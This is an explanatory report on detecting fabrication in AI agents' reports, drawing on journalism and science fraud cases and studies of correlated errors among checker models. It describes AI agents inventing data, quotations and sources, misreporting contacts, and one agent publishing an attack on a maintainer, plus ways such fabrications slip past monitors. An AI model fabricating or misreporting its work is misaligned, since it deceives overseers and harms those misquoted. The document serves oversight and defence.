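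Programmers also often give the generator a fixed starting number, or seed, so that they can repeat a run exactly. If an agent uses the same seed to simulate two experiments, the two sets of data can have the same noise, as Schön's graphs did. Their overall level and spread may differ, which hides the repetition from a casual reader. A checker can uncover it by subtracting each column's average, dividing by its standard deviation and comparing the columns. This works even if the agent has deleted the script, but not if it used a different seed each time or generated the columns in a different order.

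Real data are also messier than a quick simulation. Patients drop out, nurses leave questions blank, and someone enters a height in inches instead of centimeters. A file of 400 complete answers is therefore worth checking, although an agent can easily add gaps to invented data.

Models may also have habits that are visible only across many outputs. Huang and colleagues found that several signs of tidiness appeared in tables from different families of models. When Yang and colleagues repeated their missing-data tasks, nearly every model was consistent in whether it synthesised data for a given task. So an overseer can give an agent tasks with missing data, collect what it invents, and look for the same averages, sample sizes or lines of code in its ordinary work. The overseer will need a new collection whenever the model changes.

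Carlisle expects AI to make it easier to produce papers and spreadsheets that get past the best defences. He proposes that institutions keep a tamper-resistant record of each measurement from the moment someone takes it, so that checkers could trace numbers to their source instead of testing them for signs of invention.

Arithmetic checks are worth running on every table an agent writes, because they take almost no time and an impossible average always means that something needs correcting. But passing them is very weak evidence that the data are real. In an agent's work, they are best used to find typing errors and numbers the agent made up while writing the text. An overseer who has only a summary table should ask for the rows of data behind it and the program that produced it.

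## Asking the people who are quoted or described

People can often recognise a false quotation attributed to them without seeing a log or a data file. Publishers have mostly waited for them to complain, which sometimes works within hours and sometimes hardly works at all. A checker can also contact them first.

### Claas Relotius and Fergus Falls

Claas Relotius was a star reporter at the German news magazine Der Spiegel. He published close to 60 stories there in about seven years, according to Columbia Journalism Review, and some of them were almost entirely fictional. Der Spiegel itself exposed him in December 2018.

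Der Spiegel was famous for its fact-checking. Since 1949, its guidelines had required staff to check every fact, and the checking department had about 60 employees and an archive of more than 100 million texts. But an archive can't show what someone told a reporter in a bar. In *advice for Der Spiegel*, the blogger ayjay quotes the magazine's own account, which says that the checkers tested the small facts but the magazine trusted the journalist for the reporting on the ground.

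The checkers could contact the people in a story only with the author's permission, according to the Verification Handbook's *Organizing the newsroom for better and accurate investigative reporting*. Relotius could therefore block the check most likely to expose an invented interview. He also showed the checkers faked emails.

Lucas Graves of Oxford's Reuters Institute said that checks like Der Spiegel's aren't designed to catch deliberate fabrication (Bangor Daily News, 2018). That is a fair description of the rules, but the commission appointed by the magazine also blamed the fact-checking department for missing errors that might have exposed Relotius. *Fakten versus literarische Qualität* (Burks, 2019) describes the commission's criticism. One of those errors was in an article about Fergus Falls, a small town in Minnesota. Relotius wrote that Donald Trump won 70.4% of the local vote, but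 the actual figure was 62.6%, according to Brookings. A checker could have looked that up without phoning anyone.

Relotius went to Fergus Falls in early 2017 to write about rural America after Trump's election. Michele Anderson, who lived there, first heard about him from excited neighbours at a concert. His article described a nonexistent dark forest at the edge of town and a sign telling Mexicans to keep out. It also falsely portrayed the city administrator as a gun-obsessed man who had never seen the ocean.

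The residents had excellent evidence, since they lived in the town and the administrator knew whether he had seen the ocean. They were also independent of Relotius and had good reason to object. But some wrote to the magazine and got no answer, according to DW's *Der Spiegel files suit against fallen star*, and most were unsure what they could do and moved on, as Pulse reports. Anderson and a friend, Jake Krohn, compiled a detailed and accurate list of the falsehoods, but they published it 22 months after the concert, on the day Der Spiegel exposed Relotius, and it played no part in catching him.

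Juan Moreno, a freelancer, caught Relotius. In late 2018 the magazine assigned the two men, who had never met, a joint story about the US border. Moreno followed migrants travelling north, and Relotius wrote about armed vigilantes in Arizona. Moreno began to doubt Relotius's half and told the editors, who dismissed his concerns. Some suspected him of jealousy, according to the Organization of News Ombudsmen.

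Moreno then went to Arizona and found people Relotius claimed to have spent time with. Alabama Public Radio (2018) reported that some of them insisted they had never met him. On 3 December a woman in Arizona also questioned the story. Relotius confessed soon afterwards, but the magazine had ignored Moreno's warnings for weeks.

*Der Fall Relotius* reports that the commission found no sign that anyone else at Der Spiegel had known about the fabrications or covered for Relotius. The editors seem to have sincerely believed him over Moreno. A resident of Fergus Falls writing to a magazine in Hamburg had far less chance of persuading them than Moreno, who had a professional reputation, his own name on the article and statements from the people in it.

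### Who noticed the AI cases

The invented quotations in Ars Technica were discovered much faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular programming library, had rejected a code change from an AI agent, which then published an attack on him. Ars Technica covered the dispute on Friday 13 February 2026. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he read the article and found sentences attributed to his blog that he had never written. The site took the article offline the same day and published its retraction note that Sunday.

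This case was close to ideal for catching fabrication by waiting for a complaint. Shambaugh was following the coverage of his own dispute, had a blog on which to object, and could point to a public text that didn't contain the quotes. The site's readers could check that text in a minute.

However, Shambaugh could only guess at the cause. His blog blocks AI programs from copying its pages, so he supposed that the reporters had asked ChatGPT for quotes and that it had made some up when it couldn't open the page. But one of the two reporters, Benj Edwards, said he had been ill and in a hurry, and had mistaken ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog for Shambaugh's own words, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The site later fired him. The person quoted can establish that a quotation is false, but finding out how it got into the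 text requires the log.

In an article of 14 April 2026, the New York Times printed an AI summary as a quotation from Pierre Poilievre, and it stayed online for more than two weeks. In the quotation, he appeared to call members of his party who had joined the government "turncoats" and demand that they resign. The reporter had asked an AI tool for his recent remarks, and it returned links to a video of a speech and what looked like a transcript.

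*The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026) traces the newspaper's correction to a reader called Iris. The day after publication, Iris replied to the reporter's post on the social network Bluesky, saying that she had looked through Poilievre's March speeches and couldn't find the remark. The correction appeared on 1 May. A spokesperson blamed the delay on the reporter not using Bluesky regularly, which all but confirms that Iris's message led to the correction.

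There is no public sign that Poilievre objected, though he must have been more likely to see the article than almost anyone else a newspaper misquotes. Perhaps neither he nor his staff noticed. A politician who gives many speeches may also accept a line that sounds like him, especially if it states his position forcefully.

Two official reports from 2025 also contained invented sources, and the supposed authors did not raise the alarm in either case. For one of the reports, Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, read the published report and saw a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. Rudge found more errors and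 alerted the press. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of generative AI, and refunded part of its fee.

The US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health cited more than 500 sources. Reporters at the news site NOTUS looked them up, found seven that didn't seem to exist, and contacted the supposed authors. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, told them that the paper listed under her name was not real, and other researchers also said they hadn't written papers attributed to them. The White House blamed formatting problems and replaced the references. It didn't say whether AI had produced the original ones, but some links contained a marker that OpenAI's software leaves behind.

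Shambaugh was the only one of these people who found the problem without help. In the other cases, a reader, a reporter or an academic who knew the field noticed it first. All of these documents were public, and Rudge would not have seen Deloitte's review if it had been delivered to the department in confidence.

### Why misquoted people stay silent

Many people who are quoted or described never see the text. The Dutch journalist Peter Vandermeersch falsely quoted eight people in a single post, including Emily Bell, who directs a journalism research centre at Columbia University. She learned about it only because Menno van den Bos, a freelancer investigating Vandermeersch, contacted her centre, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). Relotius may have understood how much this helped him avoid being caught, since he resisted having his stories translated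 for readers outside Germany.

People who do see a false quotation attributed to them may not be sure it is false. Bell spent some time searching for any occasion when she might have talked about "immersive knowledge", and concluded only that, as far as she could tell, she hadn't said it. The quote that Victoria Goldiee attributed to Elaine Sutherland sounded plausible even to Sutherland.

Others know the text is wrong but decide that complaining isn't worth the trouble. They may expect the publisher to ignore them, as happened to the residents of Fergus Falls, or assume that reporters behave this way, as some of the people Jayson Blair wrote about did. Cyca also mentions fear. A source may not want to challenge one of the world's biggest newspapers, and a journalist who notices the problem may hope to work there one day.

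People probably also keep quiet when a fabrication flatters them, as the mayor in the swimming pool example might have. An AI model asked for a useful expert comment will tend to write a sensible one, so the expert it names may not object.

### The chance that anyone complains

A simple model shows how these reasons combine. Suppose a text misquotes k people. Each has a chance v of seeing it and, having seen it, a chance c of complaining. One person therefore complains with probability vc and fails to with probability 1 − vc. If they act independently, the chance that all k stay silent is (1 − vc)^k, so

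chance of at least one complaint = 1 − (1 − vc)^k

The values below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. They are based on the assumption that one in ten people who see a false quotation complain about it (c = 0.1).

| Chance that each person sees the text (v) | 1 person misquoted | 10 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, such as a widely read article | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
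| 0.01, such as a private report | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If ten people are misquoted, the chance of a complaint is about 40% for the article and about 1% for the private report. An AI agent's work is usually closer to the private report. A manager asks the agent for a briefing, perhaps five people in the company read it, and the experts it quotes don't know it exists. Such a report would have to misquote almost 700 people before a complaint became more likely than not.

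The model treats people's chances of seeing a text as independent, which they rarely are, because a private report tends either to leak or to stay private. If there is a 50% chance that all ten people see it and a 50% chance that none do, the chance of a complaint is 33% instead of the model's 40%. But the model also ignores outsiders like Iris and Rudge, so it understates how often someone objects to a public text.

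It also counts a complaint as a success, even though the author's organisation may ignore it. An overseer who wants to use this channel should therefore give people an address for complaints and have someone read them. This takes little effort, but it doesn't help with a report that nobody outside the company sees.

For the same reason, if a company gets a few complaints a month about its agent's public articles and none about the agent's internal reports, it can't conclude that the internal reports are more accurate.

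### Contacting people before they complain

The checker can instead do what Moreno did, but routinely rather than only when something seems suspicious. To check Vandermeersch's quotes, the Dutch newspaper NRC looked for them in the publications he cited and asked the people he had quoted. Seven of them confirmed that they had never made the statements, according to Euronews (2026).

For an agent's report, the overseer could proceed as follows:

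1. List everyone the report quotes or describes, and choose some at random. The agent shouldn't know in advance which ones.
2. Find their contact details independently, for instance by calling the employer's main number. An address in the agent's notes may be wrong or invented, and an agent with an email account could in principle answer the message itself.
3. Ask what contact they had with the agent or its operator, and when, before reading them the quotation. Someone who hears a plausible sentence first may simply agree with it.
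4. Then read them the exact words with the sentences around them, so that they can judge the meaning as well as the wording.
5. Record silence as "no answer". It neither confirms the quotation nor suggests that the agent made it up.

The report may be confidential, but the overseer can send each person it quotes or describes only the passage about them and ask whether it is accurate.

Contacting even a modest sample of the people quoted helps a lot. Suppose a private report quotes 40 people, four of them falsely, and the overseer contacts ten. If half reply, and everyone who replies recognises a false quotation, the overseer has about a 42% chance of finding at least one. Contacting all 40 would raise that chance to 94%. With the earlier values for a private report, the chance that one of the four complains unprompted is 0.4%. The reply rate is another illustrative assumption, and it would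 probably fall if thousands of companies sent such messages to the same well-known professors.

If the cited source of a quotation is a blog or a published speech, searching the original text first is quicker and more reliable than asking the speaker to remember it. A call is more useful when no such text exists, as with an interview that the agent supposedly conducted by phone or email. Calls also help check descriptions. For example, the city administrator in Fergus Falls could have corrected a whole character sketch in one conversation.

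A checker can also ask organisations. The survey firm that LaCour claimed to have used said it had no knowledge of the project. Similarly, the hospital or company that supposedly surveyed the 400 anonymous nurses should know whether the survey took place, even though nobody can phone the nurses themselves.

### Experts who do not exist

This method depends on the person who answers being who they claim to be. That used to be fairly safe to assume about an expert whom several newspapers had quoted, but Press Gazette's investigations suggest that it no longer is.

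In *Faces of fakery* (2026), Waugh and Ponsford looked at 250 articles that quoted experts, 50 from each of five British newspapers. They counted 24 experts who were nonexistent, untraceable or unnamed. They chose newspapers that had already quoted fake or probably fake experts, so the count isn't an estimate for the press as a whole. Most of the suspect articles came from public relations firms that wanted newspapers to mention a company or link to its website.

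One of the experts was Jessie Chambers, a travel writer with an AI-generated portrait who supposedly worked for Global Work and Travel. When Press Gazette asked, the company admitted that she was not a real person. But it defended her quotations, saying that they reflected its staff's experience and that it reviewed them internally. If a checker had asked only whether a quotation was accurate, the company could well have said yes.

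By January 2026 Press Gazette had listed more than 50 apparently fake experts who had appeared more than 1,000 times in British media. Waugh (2026), in *Named*, reports that one service that connects experts with journalists rejected 25 of 37 new applicants in a single surge of applications because it doubted they were authentic. By July Qwoted, a similar service in the United States, had banned hundreds of agencies, publicists and supposed experts. Some of those banned were real people commenting on subjects they knew nothing about, which an identity check alone wouldn't reveal.

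A later case shows a better check. "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist based in Cyprus, had appeared in the media more than 30 times, including in Forbes and Vice. In *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, Waugh (2026) reported finding no trace of her practice. Her online profiles all led back to a website that sells paint-by-numbers kits, and she didn't answer requests to verify her identity. None of the articles gave independent evidence that she existed, even though each seemed to confirm it.

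An AI agent that searches for expert opinion will find those articles. It may quote Nicolaou accurately and link to Forbes, so the quotation will pass every check of the source. If the overseer then writes to the address on her profile, whoever runs the profile can use a language model to confirm the quotation within seconds. The agent hasn't fabricated anything, but the report still presents an invented person as a real expert.

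A case study can be bogus even if the journalist interviewed the person in it. After the Telegraph admitted publishing a bogus case study, Press Gazette reported that the journalist had interviewed its subject, according to the Medical Journalists' Association's *Beware of fake case studies* (2025).

Before asking about the quotation, the checker therefore has to establish that the person exists, using records that neither the person nor the company promoting them controls. The checker can confirm a doctor through a professional register and a professor through a university's switchboard. For someone who claims to treat clients or repair roofs, Waugh has a simple and quite good test, which is to look for a way to book them. Mistakes are still possible. Press Gazette removed a dating website's spokesperson from its list of questionable experts after the company defended her expertise.

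These extra steps make the method slower than checking a link or tracing a number, so an overseer will probably reserve it for interviews and for the people whose statements matter most to the report's conclusions. It is worth the effort in those cases. Readers exposed the errors in the New York Times and Deloitte cases, but an agent's private report has no such audience, so waiting for complaints is close to useless. Phoning the people quoted or described partly makes up for this.

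## Having a rival or a second system repeat the work

A reporter who has missed a story often tries to report it too, and a scientist who admires an experiment may try to build on it. If the original material was made up, either can discover this without meaning to, when they look for the same company or survey and can't find it.

### Stephen Glass and Jukt Micronics

In May 1998 the political magazine The New Republic published "Hack Heaven" by Stephen Glass, one of its associate editors. The article described a 15-year-old who broke into the computers of a large software company, Jukt Micronics, which then decided to hire him. Adam Penenberg covered technology for Forbes Digital Tool, a website owned by the business magazine Forbes. *Shattered Glass at The New Republic* (Robertson, 1998) reports that he assumed the story was true and that he had missed it.

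To write a follow-up, Penenberg needed to find the company. A web search turned up no site. California's tax board told him that Jukt had never paid taxes, the secretary of state's office had no record of it, and none of the state's 15 area codes had a listing. The only mention of Jukt in a large news database was Glass's own article. Police and radio stations in Nevada had never heard of the anti-hacker advertisements that Glass described, and no hacker Penenberg could find knew of the conference in the story.

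Penenberg (1998), in *lies, damned lies, and fiction*, notes that it is hard to prove that something doesn't exist. He got around this by asking offices that would have known about it. A big Californian software company has to pay tax, so it should appear in official records even though a teenager can easily be absent from them.

The story had already passed The New Republic's fact-checking. Glass had worked there as an assistant editor, in effect a fact-checker, so he knew what the checkers would ask for. He forged notes, built a website for Jukt that criticised his article, and supplied a phone number that was really his brother's mobile. Penenberg used sources that Glass couldn't tamper with, instead of the evidence Glass had given the checkers.

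Charles Lane, the magazine's editor, fired Glass within days of Penenberg's questions. The magazine later found evidence of fabrication in 27 of his 41 articles (Robertson, 2001, *Ethically Challenged*), so Glass had been inventing things for some time before he wrote a story on a subject that a specialist knew well. Staff at Mother Jones, who had assigned him an article for that summer's issue, told themselves that their own fact-checkers would have stopped him (Mother Jones, 1998).

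### Michael LaCour's canvassing study

In December 2014 the journal Science published a study by Michael LaCour, a doctoral student, and Donald Green, a senior political scientist at Columbia University. They reported that one doorstep conversation with a gay canvasser made voters more supportive of same-sex marriage, and that the effect lasted for months.

Two other political scientists, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, wanted to run a similar study. In May 2015 far fewer people agreed to take part in their pilot survey than LaCour had reported for his. They asked the survey firm he had named how it had recruited so many. The firm knew nothing about the project and said it couldn't have done parts of the work. With Peter Aronow of Yale University, they then found the suspicious match between LaCour's data and an older national survey. Green asked for a retraction, and Science retracted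 the paper that month. LaCour admitted misdescribing the study's funding and the payments to participants, but stood by his results.

Broockman and Kalla could have blamed the low response rate on their own recruitment letter, but they asked the firm, and that made the difference. They never showed that canvassing doesn't work, and in 2016 they published a real experiment in Miami in which a conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

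The subject was different, but the result suggests that LaCour's general idea was partly right. If Broockman and Kalla had run their experiment without contacting the firm, many readers would have taken the result as support for his study. Although a successful replication is evidence about canvassing, it can't show that LaCour surveyed anyone.

### A source's account in Rolling Stone

In November 2014 Rolling Stone published an article by Sabrina Rubin Erdely about a gang rape at a University of Virginia fraternity, based on the account of a student it called Jackie. The journalism institute Poynter (2015) traces how other journalists came to doubt it. One of the first, Richard Bradley, had once edited Glass, and he warned on his blog that people should be most critical of stories that fit their existing biases. A Washington Post reporter then asked Erdely whether she had contacted the alleged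 ringleader, and she wouldn't say.

Reporters at the Post spoke to people connected to the story. The fraternity said it had held no party on the night in question. Three friends who had met Jackie that night remembered her giving a different account. Rolling Stone apologised in December and retracted the article the following April.

Erdely reported what Jackie had told her, and whatever was false in the account came from Jackie. The police later found no evidence that the attack had happened as described, although they did not rule out that something had happened to Jackie. Erdely's failure was that she never contacted the accused men or the three friends.

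Rolling Stone itself falsely reported that one of the friends had declined to be interviewed out of loyalty to his fraternity. He told the Post that nobody from the magazine had asked him. Erdely had relied on Jackie's word that he refused.

An AI agent can go wrong in both ways. If it accurately reports a web page whose content is invented, it is in the position Erdely was in with Jackie, and only a rival who looks for other witnesses is likely to notice. If it writes that a company "did not respond" but never contacted the company, anyone who reads the log will see at once that no message was sent.

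### Lawyers who are paid to disagree

In court, each side pays lawyers to find weaknesses in the other side's argument. In 2023 this worked well in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. About two weeks later, the airline's lawyers told the judge they couldn't find several of the cases. The judge later fined the passenger's lawyers $5,000.

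One of those lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. The airline's lawyers had a legal database, a client who wanted to win and a judge who had to read their reply, so they met all four conditions for catching a fabrication.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the opposing lawyers missed the fabrication. A California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated, WisBlawg (2025) reports. The court fined him $10,000. But it refused to award fees or costs to the opposing lawyers because they had not reported the false citations or even noticed them, according to LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025).

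A fine can be only part of what lawyers owe for filing fake citations. In March 2026 a federal appeals court fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each for more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. It also ordered them to pay the other side's full legal fees for the appeal and twice its costs, according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026). The court didn't expressly find that AI had produced the citations.

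Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* (2025) argues that after *Noland*, lawyers should check an opponent's citations to protect themselves financially. Several judges have given a broader reason. A Texas judge wrote that unflagged errors could lead to an outcome the law doesn't support. After a lawyer admitted he had not reviewed the cases his opponent cited, a Minnesota judge complained that her court should not be the last line of defence against fictional cases.

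In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side*, the law professor Eugene Volokh advises lawyers who have software that checks a whole brief to use it on their opponents' briefs, mainly because judges get annoyed when they don't. He doubts that courts will punish anyone for missing a false citation. He at first thought there was no need to check everything, and he points out that many citations support minor points that nobody disputes. Even with the software, a lawyer has to read each warning closely, rule out typing errors and write up what is left, and the client pays for those hours.

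Volokh's point about cost is a good argument against reading every cited case, but a weak one against looking up whether each case exists, which takes far less time. It would be fairer for the lawyer who cites a case to do the checking, but lawyers who file invented cases didn't check them, so somebody else has to.

Even an opponent who is paid to win will mostly check the claims that stand in the way. Claims that suit both sides, or that neither side cares about, get much less attention. At a hearing in New York, appeal judges asked a lawyer for the city why she hadn't reported apparent fabrications in another party's brief. She said she had read the brief but concentrated on a different legal question, because the passages at fault were "not our issue".

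### Running an agent again

An overseer can have a fresh copy of an AI agent repeat a task with a single command. This is cheap compared with sending a second correspondent on a reporting trip, which no newspaper could afford to do every time. But repeating the task takes about as long as the original work, which is far longer than checking the agent's report against the log.

The overseer has to start from the original question rather than the first agent's program, because if that program made up the 400 nurses, running it again may well return 62% again. A fresh agent that has never seen the first one's code, notes or report has to look for the survey itself, and may not find it.

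Two honest runs will still differ, because the agents may search for different words, choose different sources or divide the data differently, and because web pages change. Disagreement is much more informative when it concerns something that can't vary, such as the number of rows in a particular file or the wording of a particular speech. If one agent reports that a named survey had 400 respondents and another reports 250, at least one is wrong, and the overseer can open the survey to find out which.

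Invented details are fairly likely to produce this kind of conflict, because a model making up a sample size can choose from many plausible numbers. A missing source is weaker evidence, because the second agent may have given up early or been unable to get past a paywall.

For measurements, the overseer has to know how much they normally vary. Suppose that 58% of all nurses support twelve-hour shifts, and two teams each survey 400 nurses chosen at random. The standard error of the difference between their results is

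√(2 × 0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 400) = 0.035

so the two figures will be within about 7 percentage points of each other 95% of the time. A second survey that found 56% would give no reason to suspect the first team's 62%.

With computer experiments, the overseer can measure the variation directly by rerunning the experiment. Say an agent reports an accuracy of 84.8%, and ten fresh runs average 81.2% with a standard deviation of half a point. A result from the same process would rarely be more than about 1.2 points from that average, but the agent's is 3.6 points above it. The agent may have invented the number, made a programming error, used easier test questions, or reported the best of a great many runs. The gap is reason to check the log, which can usually show which of these happened.

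A model can repeat the same wrong answer, so agreement between runs doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests that put each question to a model 50 times. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time for 77% of the questions, and that answer was wrong for 48% of these high-agreement questions. Agreement did predict correctness to some extent in every comparison, and a smaller model that reasoned step by step was wrong on only 28% of its high-agreement questions.

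GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and current models answer far more of these questions correctly, so the 48% is out of date. The questions were also multiple choice, and a wrong choice is easier to repeat than an invented sample size. But rerunning a model can correct only the mistakes it makes some of the time. If a model reliably simulates data when the real data is missing, all of its runs may do so. They may even produce identical figures if each program uses the same random seed.

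### When two models miss the same fabrication

One remedy is to have a different model repeat the work or check the first model's report. This helps less if the two models have correlated errors, meaning they tend to miss the same things.

Suppose that each of two checkers misses 20% of fabrications. If their errors are independent, they will both miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If their errors are correlated, the calculation needs another term, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out for two models that judge the same claims:

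share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each checker misses, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are identical. With a correlation of 0.6, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 13.6%.

| Correlation between errors | Both checkers miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
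|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.39 | 10.2% | 49% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 32% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The middle rows of the table use measured correlations. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The highest was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Nobody seems to have published equivalent figures for spotting fabrications in agents' reports, so the table shows what effect such correlations would have and isn't a forecast.

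*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of this could be because certain wrong answers are tempting to anyone. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

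Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. They had models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. The graders favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A grader that shares a misconception with the model it grades will mark the misconception as correct. In one example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a version of the test with known answers.

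More checkers don't help much. Kohli estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Nine models whose errors have an average correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models can't raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, but unanimous mistakes would have been extremely rare if their errors were independent. Panels of people were worth roughly twice as many votes.

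Kohli counted a model's answer as an error when it differed from the majority view of 100 people. On ambiguous sentences, some of those "errors" were probably reasonable readings, which could make the models' errors look more correlated than they are. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent votes.

The format of the task also matters. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often all the models in a group fail on the same question, which limits what any vote among them can achieve. This almost never happened on multiple-choice questions, but when the same science questions required a written answer, all the models failed together on some of them. On open-ended tasks, the correlations between pairs of models also understated these joint failures by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. An agent's report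 is much closer to a written answer than to multiple choice.

### Choosing the second checker

Using a model from another company as the second system, as many people would, seems to help less than one would hope. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, using simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Disagreement revealed only about two-fifths of the errors made by the better classifier in a pair.

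In the formula, the joint error depends on each model's accuracy as well as on the correlation between their errors. If a second model from another family is less accurate, that can cancel the benefit of its lower correlation. But a lower correlation can also outweigh a loss of accuracy. A checker that misses 30% of fabrications but has a correlation of only 0.1 with the first would reduce the joint misses to 7.8%, compared with 13.6% for a more accurate checker with a correlation of 0.6.

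In the tests, the share of false claims that both checkers accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, depending on the pair. So it's better to measure a pair than to judge it by which companies made the checkers. An overseer can plant fabrications in a set of accurate reports, give the reports to both checkers and count the fabrications that both miss.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that needs no planted errors or known answers. The overseer gives each checker a claim and, separately, its opposite. The claim might be that a survey found majority support for twelve-hour shifts, and the opposite that it did not. A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If both checkers accept both claims, they share an error, which the overseer can detect without reading the survey.

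After the researchers corrected for the models' bias towards answering yes, this method revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts, depending on the dataset. It can't reveal cases in which both checkers accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those look exactly like correct answers. It also fails if the overseer words the pair so that both claims are true or both are false.

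The second checker can be a program or a person instead of a language model. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a program that matches numbers to result files makes different mistakes from a model that reads them. Two language models can also disagree a good deal, as the study's two judges did. A person with the original document is probably the most independent checker, but also the slowest.

### Other sources and a reward for finding faults

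Two very different models will still accept the same invented web page if both read it, so a rival system needs different sources as well as a different model. It should get the claims to be tested, but not the first agent's notes or list of links. For each important claim, it can do what Penenberg did and identify an independent record that would have to exist if the claim were true. The nurses' survey, for example, should have left a questionnaire at the hospital, an ethics approval or an invoice from a survey firm.

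This kind of targeted search complements a fresh run, which may cover entirely different studies and leave most of the first report's claims untested. A targeted search tests the claims that matter, but the rival starts from the first agent's conclusion and may tend to accept it.

The rival also needs a reason to look for faults. Penenberg was trying to match a rival's story, and the airline's lawyers wanted to win their case. A model asked to "review this report" has no reason like that, and may do little more than praise the report and suggest changes in wording. The overseer can give it a reason by scoring it on the faults it finds that turn out to be real.

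Rewarding the rival only for finding faults would encourage false accusations, since the rival can invent things too, so the score should include a penalty for false alarms. If a confirmed fault earns one point and a false alarm loses three, reporting a fault raises the expected score only when the chance that it is real is above 75%, because 0.75 × 1 equals 0.25 × 3. A smaller penalty produces more reports of real faults and more false alarms, which may be better for a medical report than for an internal memo. Each accusation should also come with evidence, such as the page that contradicts the claim or the record of a search that found nothing.

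The overseer must then score the rival on every kind of claim. Otherwise the rival will concentrate on the points where it expects to win, as the lawyer for New York did. Planting a few faults in dull passages would give it a reason to read those too.

Repeating work is far cheaper with agents than it was for newspapers or laboratories, but agents lack some of the independence that made human rivals useful. Penenberg had never worked with Glass or used his notes, while two leading models have probably learned from much of the same text. If the models disagree about a fixed fact, the conflict is well worth investigating, but their agreement adds little unless the overseer has measured how often both are wrong at once. For most reports, searching for evidence on the few claims that support the conclusion is probably a better use of money than repeating the whole task.

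## Hearing from people and systems inside

Colleagues can be better placed than rivals to find out whether an experiment took place. For example, a colleague might have prepared the questionnaires and can ask where the completed ones are, while a rival has to infer from the outside whether the experiment happened.

### Diederik Stapel's colleagues

Diederik Stapel was a prominent professor of social psychology at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. He became dean of his faculty in 2010 and taught his department's course on research ethics. After his fraud was exposed, the three universities where he had worked set up the Levelt, Drenth and Noort committees to investigate his whole career. *Falende wetenschap* (2012), their final report, describes his usual method of inventing data.

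Stapel would design an experiment in detail with a junior researcher, who then prepared stacks of questionnaires and often, at Stapel's request, a table of the results they expected. Stapel put everything in his car, including any chocolate bars meant for the participants, and said he was taking it to a school where he had contacts. Instead, he dumped it in a skip and made up a data file at his computer, using a blank questionnaire. A few weeks later the junior researcher received the file, and the data matched most of the predictions.

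Stapel's collaborators never saw a completed questionnaire from these schools, but they often had the data files, which contained clues missing from the published articles. Stapel had copied some scores from one experiment to another. The copying was hard to see when the rows were in order of participant number, but the copied values lined up when the committees sorted the rows by score. The committees looked for files with no missing answers, because people who fill in questionnaires by hand nearly always skip something. The data also fitted his theories too well. In several of his publications, the experiment explained 85% or even 95% of the variation in people's scores, while four out of five results in a sample of articles from leading journals in his field explained less than 35%.

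In spring 2010 a graduate student found anomalies in three of Stapel's experiments and asked for the raw data, according to Scientific American's *Reluctance to act on suspicions about fellow scientists*. The committees counted three reports to psychology staff in 2010 and 2011. The first two led to nothing, as did the suspicions of two professors. In late August 2011 three young researchers who had been collecting evidence for months took it to the head of the department. He told the rector at once, and the university suspended Stapel in early September, well over a year after the student's first doubts. Of Stapel's 137 publications, 55 were fraudulent and another 10 showed serious evidence of fraud, according to Willem Levelt, who chaired the Tilburg committee.

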